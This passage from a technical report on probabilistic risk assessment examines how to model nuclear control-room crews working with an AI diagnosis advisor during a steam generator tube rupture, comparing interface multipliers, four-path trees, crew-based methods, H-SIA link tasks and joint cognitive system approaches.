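An analyst who prefers an interface rating can object that the tree adds nothing, since some multiplier always gives the same HEP. For any single scenario this is true. The multiplier is

m = [hR + w·(hW − hR)] / h0

At w = 0.02 the multiplier is 0.796, which gives an HEP of exactly 0.01 × 0.796 = 0.00796. A reviewer who saw only this HEP could not tell which model produced it.

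The equivalence no longer holds when the analyst reuses a multiplier in a different scenario. The multiplier for the failed-sensor scenario is 6.16. Using the ordinary rupture's multiplier of 0.796 instead would give an HEP of 0.00796 where the tree gives 0.0616, an underestimate by a factor of almost eight. An analyst could avoid this by calculating a new multiplier for each scenario, but that requires w, hR and hW each time, so the analyst would still be using the tree, in their notes rather than in the PRA.

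SPAR-H's fixed levels add some rounding error, even if an analyst does the whole calculation and then picks the nearest level. The first multiplier falls between "good" (0.5) and "nominal" (1), and the second between "nominal" and "poor" (10).

The multiplier also does not show which path contributes most to the HEP. Two different advisors can share the value 0.796. One is wrong in 2% of ruptures and dangerous when wrong, as above. The other is never wrong, but its display is so awkward that crews fail with probability 0.00796 anyway. For the first advisor, halving w lowers the HEP from 0.00796 to 0.00498, and halving hW has almost the same effect, whereas halving hR lowers it only to 0.00698. For the second, work on wrong advice would achieve nothing, and only a better display would help. A plant that wants to spend money on training or a software update needs to know which kind of advisor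 it has.

The tree has a weakness of the same kind, because hR and hW also depend on the scenario. When a sensor has failed, operators who check the display against their instruments may see the same false reading, so 0.3 is probably too low there. Averaging over scenarios makes this worse. Strigini and colleagues give an example with invented but realistic numbers for failures to spot cancer:

| Type of case | Share of cases in the field | Machine misses | Reader fails if machine misses | Reader fails if machine succeeds |
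|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.9 | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| Difficult | 0.1 | 0.41 | 0.9 | 0.4 |

The correct overall failure probability is 0.189. Averaging each column before applying the formula gives about 0.175 because it omits a covariance. The advisor misses most often on the cases where a miss raises the failure probability most.

The example also suggests that effort is better spent on the difficult cases. Cutting the machine's misses tenfold on the easy cases, which are nine-tenths of the total, lowers the result only from 0.189 to 0.187, while the same improvement on the difficult cases lowers it to 0.171. A PRA already divides accidents into scenarios, so it can hold a separate w, hR and hW for each one. But the analyst would have to divide tube ruptures further, at least into those with and without failed instruments.

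### A model of an advisor in a tube rupture

Lee, Kim and Seong (2008), in *An analytical approach to quantitative effect estimation of operation advisory system*, built a model of this kind for a scenario very close to the running case. Their advisory system has four parts, one for each stage of an operator's work. Digital indicators support detection, a fault diagnosis system supports situation assessment, a computerised procedure system supports the choice of response, and an operation validation system checks the operator's actions and interrupts those that look wrong.

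The analysis starts with an event tree for one operator without any aid. The operator has to read the indicators, assess the situation, select the operation and carry it out, and the outcome is correct only if all four steps are correct. The error probabilities for reading, omitting a step and choosing a control come from THERP.

Lee and colleagues model two of the four aids by replacing one error probability with another, much as a PSF does, and leave the shape of the tree unchanged. Digital indicators lower the probability of a reading error, for example from 0.003 to 0.001 in an easy step-by-step task. The computerised procedure system's check-off marks for completed steps lower the probability of an omission in a long procedure from 0.01 to 0.003.

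The other two aids add branches, because each can disagree with the operator. With the fault diagnosis system, the probability of a correct assessment becomes

bc·(fc + fw·q) + bw·fc·r

Here bc and bw are the probabilities that the operator's own assessment is correct or wrong, and fc and fw are the same for the diagnosis system. The formula adds three ways to succeed:

- The operator and the system are both right (bc·fc).
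- The operator is right, the system is wrong, and the operator keeps the correct assessment, with probability q (bc·fw·q).
- The operator is wrong, the system is right, and the operator changes to the correct assessment, with probability r (bw·fc·r).

If both are wrong, the model assumes failure. It gives no chance that two conflicting wrong answers would make the operator think again.

The operation validation system works similarly. The operator succeeds either by acting correctly or, after a mistake that the system detects, by heeding the warning with probability s.

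The diagnosis formula is a special case of the four-path tree, with w = fw, hR = bw·(1 − r) and hW = 1 − bc·q. The system's benefit is bw·fc·r, the probability that the operator's assessment is wrong and the system corrects it. Its harm is bc·fw·(1 − q), the probability that the assessment is right and the system spoils it. If q and r are both 0.5, the benefit exceeds the harm only when the system is wrong less often than the operator.

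#### Cases, inputs and results

The scenario is a tube rupture in a Westinghouse-type 900-megawatt plant where the sensors for pressurizer pressure, the main pressure reading of the reactor's cooling system, have all failed from a common cause. The automatic protection does not trip the reactor, meaning shut it down, so the operator has to do it by hand. The operator must also isolate the damaged steam generator. Lee and colleagues estimated the failure probability for each task in seven cases:

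1. Analogue indicators and no other aid.
2. Digital indicators.
3. Analogue indicators with fault diagnosis.
4. Digital indicators with fault diagnosis.
5. Analogue indicators with computerised procedures.
6. Digital indicators with fault diagnosis and computerised procedures.
7. All four aids.

They calculated the results with a Bayesian network that has four plant states (normal operation, tube rupture and two other accidents) and fifteen indicators. After every reading, the simulated operator updates the probability of each state using Bayes' rule.

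Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the inputs for the aids are assumptions. They tried three reliability levels, 99.9%, 99% and 95%, for both the diagnosis and the validation systems. A skilled operator has q and r of 0.5 and s of 0.7; a novice has q and r of 0.3 and s of 0.5. The table shows the probability of failing to isolate the generator, for skilled operators first and novices second.

| Aids | 99.9% reliable | 99% reliable | 95% reliable |
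|---|---|---|---|
| None (case 1) | 0.0228 / 0.0290 | same | same |
| Digital indicators (case 2) | 0.0199 / 0.0240 | same | same |
| Digital indicators and diagnosis (case 4) | 0.0152 / 0.0185 | 0.0197 / 0.0247 | 0.0296 / 0.0385 |
| All four aids (case 7) | 0.0067 / 0.0104 | 0.0112 / 0.0166 | 0.0212 / 0.0306 |

With the most reliable aids, the whole package cuts a skilled operator's failure probability by about 71%. At 95% reliability, it raises the failure probability for novices in this task and for both novices and skilled operators in the reactor-trip task.

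The diagnosis system looks better in the fourth row than in the third. Adding diagnosis at 99% reliability to digital indicators lowers the skilled operator's failure probability by only 1% and slightly raises the novice's. Much of the package's benefit at that reliability must come from the other aids. None of the seven cases combines digital indicators and computerised procedures without the diagnosis system, so we can't tell from the results how much diagnosis adds to the full package.

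Lee and colleagues conclude that less-skilled operators benefit more. In the reactor-trip task at 99.9% reliability, failure probability falls by 0.0164 for novices and 0.0125 for more-skilled operators. The proportional drops are nearly the same, at 70% and 71%, because novices start from a higher failure probability.

### How far to trust those results

A hand calculation raises a doubt about the paper's figures. In the reactor-trip task without aids, the skilled operator diagnoses the rupture correctly with probability 0.99249. Multiplying this by 0.99, the probability of omitting no step in a long procedure, and subtracting the result from 1 gives a failure probability of 0.0174, which matches the paper. With a 99% reliable diagnosis system and q = r = 0.5, the formula gives a correct assessment with probability 0.9912. The same calculation then gives a failure probability of about 0.0187,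 but the paper reports 0.0166.

The diagnosis system makes the skilled operator slightly worse according to the formula, but helps according to the published figure. The formula's result fits the rule above, since the system is wrong 1% of the time and the operator only 0.75%. A q of about 0.7 would come close to the paper's numbers for skilled operators at all three reliability levels, but the stated value is 0.5. The network may include something the formula leaves out. Either way, whether the advisor appears to help depends on a recovery probability that nobody measured.

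The diagnosis system's errors also appear unconnected to the failed sensors. In the network, sensor failures affect what the indicators display and what the operator concludes. The diagnosis system has a fixed reliability of 95%, 99% or 99.9%, and Lee and colleagues describe no link between that number and the pressure sensors, all of which have failed in the scenario. They do not specify which signals the system reads, but it needs plant data to make a diagnosis. A doctoral thesis from the same institute, *Development and quantitative effect estimation of an integrated decision support system* (2007), describes a fault diagnosis advisor built from two kinds of neural network. If such a network takes in pressurizer pressure, it receives a false value in every run of this scenario.

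If the false value lowered the system's reliability to 80%, the formula would give a skilled operator a misdiagnosis probability of about 0.10, compared with 0.0075 without the system. The probability could be higher, because this calculation keeps q at 0.5 even though the operator would be checking the advice against the same false reading.

#### Judging before or after seeing the advice

The formula also assumes that the operator first makes an assessment alone, described by bc and bw, and then keeps or changes it, described by q and r. If a diagnosis is on the screen from the first minute, the crew may never form an independent assessment, so bc has no clear meaning.

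Strigini and colleagues faced the same question with X-rays. Readers were supposed to examine the films before looking at the computer's marks. Their first model assumed this order, but they judged it unsuitable because nothing in the experimental or clinical setting would ensure that readers kept to it, and readers might depart from it without noticing. Their alternative was the formula with hR and hW, which makes no assumption about when people form their judgement.

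Experiments on reliance often need people to make their own decision before they see the advice, an order that a control room cannot guarantee. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) assumes access to the person's prediction before the person sees the recommendation, so that researchers can compare the final decision with what the person or the AI would have achieved alone. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) defines measures that correspond to q and r. When the person was right at first and the advice was wrong, q is the share of cases in which the person kept the original decision. When the person was wrong at first and the advice was right, r is the share in which the person switched. Neither measure captures reliance when the first decision and the advice agree.

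A simulator study could obtain both quantities by asking the crew for a diagnosis before switching the advisor on. Diagnosing first might make crews more critical of the advice than they would be in the plant. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a survey of such measures, also finds limited research on whether they are valid across domains. For a PRA it is safer to measure hR and hW directly, with the advisor running as it would in the plant, and to use q and r to explain the results.

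### Machine failures as events in other risk models

Control-room analysis already includes separate events for machine failure. In a presentation on digital control-room interfaces, Idaho National Laboratory (2024) first uses a fault tree to estimate a probability of 9.21 × 10⁻⁴ that the interface degrades, so that it fails to raise alarms and display safety variables accurately. It then performs an HRA of the operator's response with the degraded interface. The fault-tree result corresponds to w and the HRA result to hW.

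The method is hard to apply to a machine-learning advisor. An analyst can trace a blank or inaccurate display to equipment and software whose failure rates can be estimated. An advisor can give a wrong diagnosis while every component works as designed, because the accident differs from those in its training data. A fault tree of components has no event for this kind of error, so the analyst must estimate w from other evidence.

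Wen (2023), in *The Digital Divide in Process Safety*, models machine and human failures in one Bayesian network for process plants such as chemical works, arguing that research on human error usually ignores AI failure. Wen mostly uses "AI" to mean the automatic control system, including its alarms and emergency shutdown. The operator stands by and intervenes when the automation fails.

The worked case is a vessel that separates gas from liquid and can explode if the pressure rises too far. Wen compares three methods of estimating the accident probability, and runs the Bayesian network twice, with the most and the least favourable inputs:

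| Method | Accident probability |
|---|---|
| Published fault tree without any operator action | 8.15 × 10⁻⁴ in one year |
| Multiplying the failure probabilities of four layers of protection | 1.00 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Bayesian network, most favourable inputs | 7.62 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Bayesian network, least favourable inputs | 1.10 × 10⁻⁴ |

The second method multiplies failure probabilities of 0.01 for the control system, 0.1 for operator intervention, 0.01 for the safety system and 0.01 for manual shutdown, treating the four failures as independent. The network's estimates are 76 to 1,100 times higher than this product. The network's inputs include probabilities for ten kinds of machine failure, such as 0.027 to 0.056 for "model uncertainty", and human error probabilities from the NRC's IDHEAS-DATA for fifteen conditions such as noise and fatigue.

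Wen compares the network with the fault tree and concludes that human participation significantly compensates for AI failure. The comparison supports this only weakly, because the inputs changed along with the method. The fault tree gives a pressure sensor a failure probability of 0.0125 in a year, while the network uses 0.105 to 0.215 for sensor failure. The tables linking causes to effects rest on expert judgement, and Wen takes error probabilities for single conditions from IDHEAS-DATA without doing the full IDHEAS calculation. Wen accepts that ranges this imprecise are suitable only for comparing options.

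Operators in Wen's model also enter only after the automation has failed, unlike those in an advisor model, so they can either stop an accident or fail to stop it. The model has no path in which the machine's wrong diagnosis misleads an operator who would otherwise have been right. That path accounts for three-quarters of the HEP in the tube rupture at w = 0.02. To use the network for an advisor, an analyst would have to add a link from the machine's diagnosis to the operator's, with hR and hW as its probabilities, and a link from each shared sensor to both diagnoses.

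## Representing the advisor as a member of the crew

The four-path tree treats the crew as a single unit that succeeds or fails after seeing the advice. In a real control room, one operator may notice that the display is wrong and not tell the supervisor, or the supervisor may hear the warning and dismiss it. Some HRA methods model these exchanges between people, and an analyst can adapt one to include the advisor as a crew member. The adapted method splits hW, the HEP after wrong advice, into steps that training or design could improve.

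### How crew-based methods describe several people

Joe and Boring (2014) pointed out in *Modeling and Quantification of Team Performance in Human Reliability Analysis* that American regulations require nuclear plants to have crews of operators, yet aspects of team performance remain underspecified. Much of the work on filling this gap builds on a model called IDAC ("information, decision and action in crew context"). Chang and Mosleh (2007) developed it in *Cognitive modeling and dynamic probabilistic simulation of operating crew response* to predict the probabilities of a control-room crew's possible responses during an accident.

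IDAC divides each operator's work into three stages. The operator takes in information, then works out the state of the plant and chooses a response, then carries it out. A set of PSFs represents the operator's mental state, which influences all three stages. A failure at any stage is enough to cause the HFE.

In a doctoral thesis, Azarkhil (2013), in *Dynamic Behavior of Operating Crew in Complex Systems*, extended the model to teams. The crew has a decision maker, normally the shift supervisor, as well as action takers who operate the equipment and a consultant who gives advice. One action taker works out in the plant. The crew then goes through the IDAC stages together:

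1. The action takers report what they see, and the decision maker identifies the plant's state, asking the consultant if it is unclear.
2. The decision maker chooses a plan, again with the consultant's help if necessary.
3. The decision maker requests the actions, and the action takers carry them out and confirm them.

Crew members can also catch each other's mistakes. Azarkhil took this part of the model from research by Sasou and Reason, who divided recovery into detecting an error, indicating it to the rest of the team and correcting it. The error remains uncorrected if any of these steps fails.

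The three steps can account for the hW of about 0.3 in the tube rupture example. Suppose the display shows the wrong accident. With invented numbers, someone detects this with probability 0.8 and tells the supervisor with probability 0.9, and the crew then finds the right diagnosis in time with probability 0.97. The crew recovers with probability 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.97 ≈ 0.70, so hW is about 0.30.

If the plant trained operators to speak up, and the probability that they tell the supervisor rose to 0.99, hW would fall to about 0.23. With w = 0.02 and hR = 0.002 as before, the HEP would fall from 0.0080 to 0.0066, without any change to the advisor. An analyst could not tell from a single value for hW that this training might be worthwhile.

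The evidence on how much communication matters is mixed. Azarkhil's thesis cites a study of Japanese plants that attributed 25% of human-error incidents to communication failures. It also cites a simulator experiment on a steam generator tube rupture, in which Broberg and colleagues found that communication style alone could not explain why some crews were faster than others. They considered the shift supervisor's leadership style the major factor. An analyst therefore has some reason to model the supervisor separately, but little basis for precise numbers.

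A newer version, team-centred IDAC, came out in 2025. Correa-Jullian, Ramos and colleagues (2025) report in *Human-Autonomy Teams* that Azarkhil and colleagues used it to examine how a team's way of sharing tasks and managing errors affects its performance.

### Crew failure modes in Phoenix

Phoenix, the method that Jafarli and Al-Douri applied to Flight 302, connects this model of the crew to the PRA. Ekanem and Mosleh describe its three layers in *Phoenix*. The top layer is a crew response tree, which sets out the paths by which the crew can succeed or fail at a safety function. The analyst builds the tree from a flowchart whose first question is whether the plant starts the function automatically. Ekanem and Mosleh give steam generator isolation as an example of a function that the plant does not start automatically, so in the tube rupture isolation depends on the crew.

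The middle layer consists of fault trees whose basic events are crew failure modes, the specific ways a crew can fail. Of the nineteen modes, nine involve gathering information, seven making decisions and three taking action. Ekanem and Mosleh define the modes as mutually exclusive so that analysts do not count the same failure twice. The bottom layer is a Bayesian network of PSFs that determines how likely each mode is.

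Some of these modes also fit a diagnosis advisor:

| Crew failure mode in Phoenix | Possible equivalent in the advisor |
|---|---|
| Data incorrectly processed | The software mishandles a valid signal |
| Wrong data source attended to | The software relies on a failed sensor |
| Plant state misdiagnosed | The display names the wrong accident or generator |
| Information miscommunicated | The label does not make clear which generator is meant |
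| Decision to delay action | The software withholds its diagnosis until it is more certain |
| Procedure step omitted intentionally | None |
| Action on wrong component | None, because the advisor operates nothing |

The equivalents are only labels and have no probabilities attached. In Phoenix, the probability of a misdiagnosis depends on conditions such as stress, training and the crew's knowledge, and the Bayesian network describes how those conditions affect people. An analyst who entered an advisor's "stress" as nominal would get the error probability of a person under nominal stress.

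*The Phoenix HRA Approach* (Mosleh, Ramos and colleagues, 2024) reports a comparison of Phoenix with methods such as SPAR-H and IDHEAS in nearly twenty detailed scenarios. The methods gave human error probabilities within an order of magnitude of each other and ranked the events consistently, but their results for dependent human failure events differed markedly. That difference matters here because an advisor's failures and those of the operators who read its advice are likely to be dependent. The agreement is also no evidence that Phoenix would work for a machine, because the methods were designed for human crews.

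### What it takes to give a machine a role

The consultant is the closest role to an AI advisor, but the two give advice at different times. In Azarkhil's model, the decision maker first tries to identify the plant's state and asks the consultant only if that fails. A diagnosis display shows its answer without a request, so an analyst who put the advisor in the consultant's place would again be assuming that the decision maker first assesses the plant independently.

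The analyst has to describe what the advisor takes in, how it reaches a diagnosis and how it presents that diagnosis, and then identify how each stage can fail. The model also needs to include the messages the advisor and the operators send each other, and a probability for every failure.

The definition of the HFE may also have to change, since the NRC's refers only to people. In *Causal Pathways Leading to Human Failure Events in Information-Gathering System Response Activities*, Levine, Al-Douri and Groth describe HFEs as ending in a human-machine team's failure to complete a plant objective. Under this definition, a wrong diagnosis from the advisor is one of the causes inside the HFE, so an analyst who also keeps "advice wrong" as a separate event in the PRA counts it twice.

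A simulation could replace fixed trees. *TEAM-SimHRA* (Xiao, Tong and colleagues, 2026) used language models to play three members of a control-room crew with different ranks, and re-enacted the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. The simulated crew at Three Mile Island took 134.8 minutes to reach the right decision, compared with 138 in reality. However, a moderator program secretly corrected any agent that drifted into historically implausible behaviour, which weakens this match as evidence. The simulations also passed only 43.5% and 52.6% of the plausibility checks. All three roles are human, so the study does not show how a crew would treat an AI advisor, although a researcher could add one as a fourth participant.

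### Human-System Interaction in Autonomy

In *Human-system concurrent task analysis for maritime autonomous surface ship operation and safety*, Ramos, Thieme and colleagues (2019) developed Human-System Interaction in Autonomy (H-SIA), a method designed from the start for both people and machines. It covers ships that sail partly by themselves while operators on shore supervise or control them. Ramos and colleagues considered existing methods inadequate for this kind of collaboration, especially when the ship's level of autonomy changes during a voyage.

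H-SIA starts with an event sequence diagram, which shows what can happen after an initiating event and includes events involving any of the agents, human or machine. The analyst then carries out a concurrent task analysis, which lists the tasks of each agent that must succeed for the events in the diagram to succeed. The lists are set side by side to show where one agent's task depends on another's.

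Task analysis can go on indefinitely, since an analyst can always divide a task into smaller ones. According to the B. John Garrick Institute for the Risk Sciences' *Concurrent Task Analysis for Autonomous Systems Safety*, the rules for stopping require the analyst to separate the information, decision and action stages for every agent, and to identify three kinds of task:

- Interface tasks give something to another agent or receive it, such as a command, a request or data.
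- Parallel tasks support the others and must continue the whole time.
- Trigger tasks have an outcome that determines whether a later task takes place.

The first version of H-SIA had no model of failure. In *A generic approach to analysing failures in human–system interaction in autonomy*, Ramos, Thieme and colleagues (2020) added fault trees that trace a failure of the whole system down to basic events. They apply the trees to a ship collision and present them as generic enough for different designs. *Human-System Concurrent Task Analysis* (2020) applies the task analysis to underwater vehicles that inspect subsea installations, and discusses using the results to write operating procedures.

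These machines all do something physical, whereas a control-room advisor only displays information. The advisor therefore has few tasks of its own, and most of what H-SIA can contribute concerns the links between it and the people.

### Link tasks in the tube rupture

For the tube rupture, the event sequence diagram starts with the broken tube. The instruments register it, the advisor displays a diagnosis, the crew decides which generator is damaged, and an operator isolates it. The simplest useful analysis has three agents:

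| Stage | Advisor | Operator | Supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Receives pressures, radiation levels and water levels | Reads the instruments and the advisor's display | Hears the operator's report |
| Decision | Computes a diagnosis and a confidence value | Compares the diagnosis with the instruments | Decides which generator to isolate |
| Action | Displays the result | Reports, and later closes the valves | Orders the isolation |

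Applying the Institute's rules to these tasks exposes links that the four-path tree leaves out. The following are the most important:

| Link task | Type | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Operator reads the advisor's confidence | Interface | Operator notices the diagnosis but overlooks the low confidence |
| Operator compares the diagnosis with the water level in each generator | Trigger | Operator skips the check, or uses the same failed sensor as the advisor |
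| Operator tells the supervisor the diagnosis and its source | Interface | Supervisor thinks the operator has confirmed it independently |
| Operator tells the advisor that an instrument is out of service | Interface | The software cannot accept this information, or nobody enters it |
| Operator watches for a change in the diagnosis | Parallel | The advisor corrects itself after the crew has stopped looking |

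The step "Operator reads the advisor's confidence" needs two failure events. In the first, the operator misreads or overlooks the value, which is a human error. In the second, the value is high but the diagnosis is wrong, so the operator can read it correctly and still be misled. Better operator training would make only the first less likely.

The supervisor may also count one piece of evidence twice. Suppose the operator reads a diagnosis on the display and says, "It's a rupture in generator B." If the supervisor then sees the same diagnosis on the display, it may seem to have two independent sources, although both statements come from the advisor. The plant could easily prevent this by requiring operators to name the source of a diagnosis when they report it.

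Timing matters for the last link in the table. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (2025) describes the human and the autonomous system as having separate decision loops, possibly at very different speeds, with many team failures arising where the loops interact. An advisor could revise its diagnosis every few seconds, while a crew working through a procedure might reconsider the diagnosis only at certain steps.

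The analyst can now draw a fault tree for "crew isolates the intact generator". In one branch, the advisor names the wrong generator and the operator's comparison does not reveal the error. In another, the advisor is right, but the operator or the supervisor confuses the two generators. The analyst could not have identified this event from the task lists alone, because they contain only what must go right.

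The drawback is that the five links require more estimates than the four-path tree, which needed only w, hR and hW. Each link needs at least one failure probability, and the confidence link needs two, for a total of at least six. Few of these numbers exist, so for now the link tasks are more useful for finding design problems and planning experiments than for calculating a more accurate HEP.

### Performance-shaping factors for a machine

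Correa-Jullian and colleagues examined whether PSFs could describe a machine as well as a person. They considered a fleet of driverless passenger vehicles that operate within defined conditions, supported by remote operators in a control room who might identify an object for a vehicle or suggest a route around an obstacle. Here the machine acts and the human often advises, the reverse of the tube rupture, so the PSFs need some adaptation.

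The table shows their main proposals, with evidence that an analyst might seek for a diagnosis advisor:

| Human factor | Counterpart in the driving system | Evidence for the diagnosis advisor |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | How the system allocates its resources | Whether it slows down when many alarms arrive together |
| Physical and psychological abilities | Resource availability: condition of sensors and software, energy, memory, processing capacity | Which instrument signals it can lose and still work |
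| Experience and knowledge | System maturity: exposure to data, test performance, extent of the certified operating conditions | Its results on ruptures with failed instruments |
| Bias | Bias from training data, algorithms or sensors | Whether its training data contained mostly large ruptures |
| Risk tolerance | Safety margins and confidence thresholds | How certain it must be before it displays a diagnosis |

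Attention, bias and risk tolerance keep their human names or a close equivalent. Experience carries over less directly because a machine's experience comes from its data, design and testing, so Correa-Jullian and colleagues propose a new factor, system maturity. They also introduce resource availability, which covers the machine's counterpart to fatigue and the effects of too much information or too little time. They suggest that risk tolerance may represent stress and perceived urgency better than those terms do.

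The confidence threshold is the easiest of these factors to connect to the HEP. In the earlier example, the crew failed with probability 0.3 after wrong advice, 0.02 after no advice and 0.002 after right advice. Replacing a wrong diagnosis with silence therefore lowers the failure probability by 0.28, and replacing a right one raises it by 0.018. With these numbers, a stricter threshold lowers the HEP as long as it suppresses no more than about fifteen right diagnoses for each wrong one. Plant staff need test data to determine whether the advisor's confidence separates right from wrong diagnoses that well.

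Correa-Jullian and colleagues give no probabilities or multipliers for any of the factors, and they acknowledge that validation remains difficult because there are few data on remote supervision. A multiplier would also need a base probability, and no HRA method supplies one for a diagnosis system. For now, an analyst can use the factors to decide what evidence to request from a vendor, but not to convert a rating for "system maturity" into w.

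### Where the comparison with a colleague fails

An advisor can do some of what a good colleague does, such as offering a second opinion and reminding the crew of a possibility they have dismissed. It may be better at this than a junior operator, who may be afraid to contradict the supervisor. Sasou and Reason listed too steep a gradient of authority and too much professional courtesy among the causes of team errors, and neither would inhibit a display.

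A display that shows only its own diagnosis does not challenge the crew, because the software has no information about what the crew believes. The crew must notice any disagreement. To challenge a decision, the advisor would have to receive the crew's diagnosis or monitor the crew's actions, as the operation validation system in Lee and colleagues' model did. If a vendor describes the advisor as cross-checking the crew, the analyst should check whether it receives either input.

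The advisor also works only from its inputs. Operators can telephone a colleague near the steam lines, remember yesterday's maintenance or doubt a gauge that has stuck before. Azarkhil cites field studies in which information from operators out in the plant had a major effect on the quality of the control room's actions. The advisor lacks such information unless someone enters it, so it can be confidently wrong about a fact that everyone in the room knows.

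The advisor is also not accountable for its advice, whereas a human consultant who gives bad advice may have to explain it afterwards. Some of the PSFs in Azarkhil's model, such as commitment to the role and concern for safety, depend on crew members caring about the outcome and have no counterpart in the software. The supervisor remains responsible for the decision, and an analyst should not credit the crew with an extra person who shares that responsibility.

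The advisor also repeats its errors. A new shift brings people with different training and memories who may question what the last crew believed, but the display will give the same wrong diagnosis from the same data. If two independent consultants are each wrong in 2% of ruptures, both are wrong in 0.04%. If two copies of the software share a fault and receive similar data, both could be wrong in nearly 2%, fifty times as often. A second unit running the same advisor would therefore add almost no reassurance. Correa-Jullian and colleagues similarly do not expect individual variation within a vehicle fleet.

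### The dispute over machines as team members

Researchers define a "human-autonomy team" as a group in which people work towards a shared goal with at least one machine that has some degree of agency, interdependence and proactivity. The diagnosis advisor only partly meets this definition. It is proactive if it displays its diagnosis unasked, and the crew may depend on it, but it makes no decisions about how to run the plant.

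Correa-Jullian and colleagues argue for the team perspective because it lets analysts examine people and machines in comparable detail and draw on existing tools and research. They also prefer it to treating operators merely as users of technology. Team members can compensate for one another's errors, so designers have a reason to ask how the machine will help the operator recover and how the operator will correct the machine. The link tasks above show that these questions can reveal weaknesses.

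The same research also gives reasons not to represent the advisor as a member of the crew. Correa-Jullian and colleagues, drawing on earlier work on human-autonomy teaming, write that a team needs shared mental models, mutual monitoring, backup behaviour and adaptability to manage errors effectively. A diagnosis display falls short on all four. It has no model of what the crew believes, and it cannot monitor them unless it receives data on their actions. It cannot take over a task, and its behaviour may stay fixed until the next software update. Correa-Jullian and colleagues also think that team cohesion and role awareness probably apply more to the human operators.

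Mutual monitoring is also hard for the humans, who tend to lose awareness as automation becomes more reliable. Endsley calls this the "automation conundrum" in *Situation awareness and the future of automation*. Crew members can ask a human colleague to explain an unusual answer, and the colleague may notice a mistake while explaining it. They can't do this with an advisor that can only repeat its diagnosis. This difference remains even if, as a supporter of the team view could argue, people also stop checking a colleague who is always right.

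Much of this disagreement is about what operators should believe about the machine, and an analyst can list the machine's tasks without settling that question. The analyst can give the advisor its own tasks, links and failure events in the PRA without crediting it with human qualities, and the plant can train its crews to treat the display as an instrument that is sometimes wrong. The modelling choice is harder to defend when the analyst uses the word "team" to justify credit for recovery. That credit should depend on a specific link, such as the operator comparing the diagnosis with the water levels, and on evidence from crews that the link works when the advice is wrong.

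## Analysing operators and advisor as one joint system

An analyst can also treat the operators, advisor, display, instruments and procedures as one unit and estimate the probability that it fails to isolate the damaged generator. The idea comes from cognitive systems engineering, a field that Erik Hollnagel and David Woods originated in the early 1980s. Baxter (2011), in *Cognitive Systems Engineering*, traces much of the field to work on industrial control, particularly nuclear power, and to dissatisfaction with models that treated people as simple information processors.

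### What counts as a joint cognitive system

Sanderson (2017), in *Understanding Cognitive Work*, reports Hollnagel and Woods's definitions. A cognitive system is one capable of "anti-entropic behavior", meaning that it can control what it does. It may be a person or an intelligent device. A joint cognitive system combines a cognitive system with at least one other cognitive system, object or rule that it uses in its work. An operator with a paper procedure fits this definition, so the analyst can apply it to an operator with an AI advisor without deciding whether the advisor is a colleague or an instrument.

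According to Baxter, a system's boundary depends on the system's purpose and the focus of the analysis. For the isolation event, a sensible boundary would include the control-room crew, the advisor, the instruments and the procedures. It would also include the operator in the plant if the crew relies on that person to close a valve.

Sanderson explains that Woods objects to studying people, their tools and the demands of the outside world separately because they affect one another too strongly for the separate results to be combined. Evidence about the joint system must therefore come from qualified people facing realistic demands with representative tools. For the tube rupture, that means trained operators in a simulator with the actual display.

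Suppose an unaided crew fails in 1% of ruptures and the advisor is wrong in 2%. If the pair failed only when both failed, and the failures were independent, its failure probability would be 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002. The four-path tree gave 0.00796, about forty times as much, because wrong advice can mislead a crew that would otherwise have succeeded, an effect that neither the 1% nor the 2% includes.

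### The argument against dividing up the tasks

Designers have often started by asking which tasks people do better and which machines do better. This approach goes back to Paul Fitts's work in 1951, and specialists later nicknamed it MABA-MABA, for "men are better at, machines are better at". According to *The ironies of human factors* (2025), Fitts proposed training, design and automation as remedies for human weakness, partly to make people perform as reliably as the machines engineers compared them to.

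Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, argue that lists of what people and machines each do better cannot improve coordination between them. In their view, dividing the work by quantity fails because automation changes people's work qualitatively and forces them to adapt their skills and routines. Instead of asking who does what, they would ask, "How do we make them get along together?"

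In the tube rupture, a designer might assign the diagnosis to the advisor and leave the crew to decide on the response and operate the valves. The crew would then judge whether to believe the advisor's diagnosis instead of making their own from the readings. An HEP for crews that diagnose accidents themselves applies to a task this crew would no longer perform.

Dekker and Woods make an argument about design and give no failure probabilities. Their argument is a strong objection to combining separately measured reliabilities for a crew and an advisor. It is a weaker objection to hR and hW, which both describe a crew already working with the advisor.

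### One event for the pair

In the PRA, the joint approach uses a single event, "operators with the advisor fail to isolate the damaged generator in time". The cut set contributes f × hJ × c, where hJ is the probability that the operators and advisor together fail.

The most direct way to estimate hJ is to run crews through the accident in a simulator with the advisor switched on and count the failures. If the advisor is wrong as often as it would be in a real rupture, the share of failed runs estimates (1 − w)·hR + w·hW, so the analyst doesn't need separate values for w, hR or hW. Estimating a failure probability near 0.01 takes far more runs than most plants could carry out, so an analyst will usually have to combine a few runs with a model.

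A direct count can also include recoveries from cases where operator and advisor are both wrong at first, which a model like Lee and colleagues' leaves out. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) describes how exchanging information may lead a person and an AI to an answer that neither proposed at first.

Treating the advisor as a PSF also leaves one event in the PRA, but the PSF adjusts a starting value for the human alone, such as SPAR-H's 0.01 for diagnosis. The joint estimate needs no such starting value. If crews with the advisor fail in 0.8% of ruptures, hJ is 0.008, with no further adjustment for the quality of the display. The unaided HEP is needed only to judge whether the advisor has helped.

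The two approaches can work together. Bye, who defends methods that start from the human, also wants validation requirements to apply to the whole system, whatever technology it contains. A plant could therefore rate the interface in the usual way and check the rating in trials of the whole system.

### A signal-detection model of operator and monitor

*Systems with Human Monitors* (Sorkin and Woods, 1985) models an operator who works with an automated monitor, for example in a power plant control room. The monitor raises an alert when its inputs suggest something abnormal, and the operator may then examine the data and confirm or reject the alert. The paper treats the operator and monitor as partly correlated noisy channels.

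Signal-detection theory describes such a channel by its sensitivity, d. Suppose an observer must decide whether a tube has ruptured or another accident has occurred. The evidence varies from one occasion to the next, but its average is higher after a rupture. The sensitivity is the distance between the two averages divided by the standard deviation of the noise. If both accidents are equally likely, an observer with d = 2 who puts the cutoff halfway between the averages is wrong about 16% of the time.

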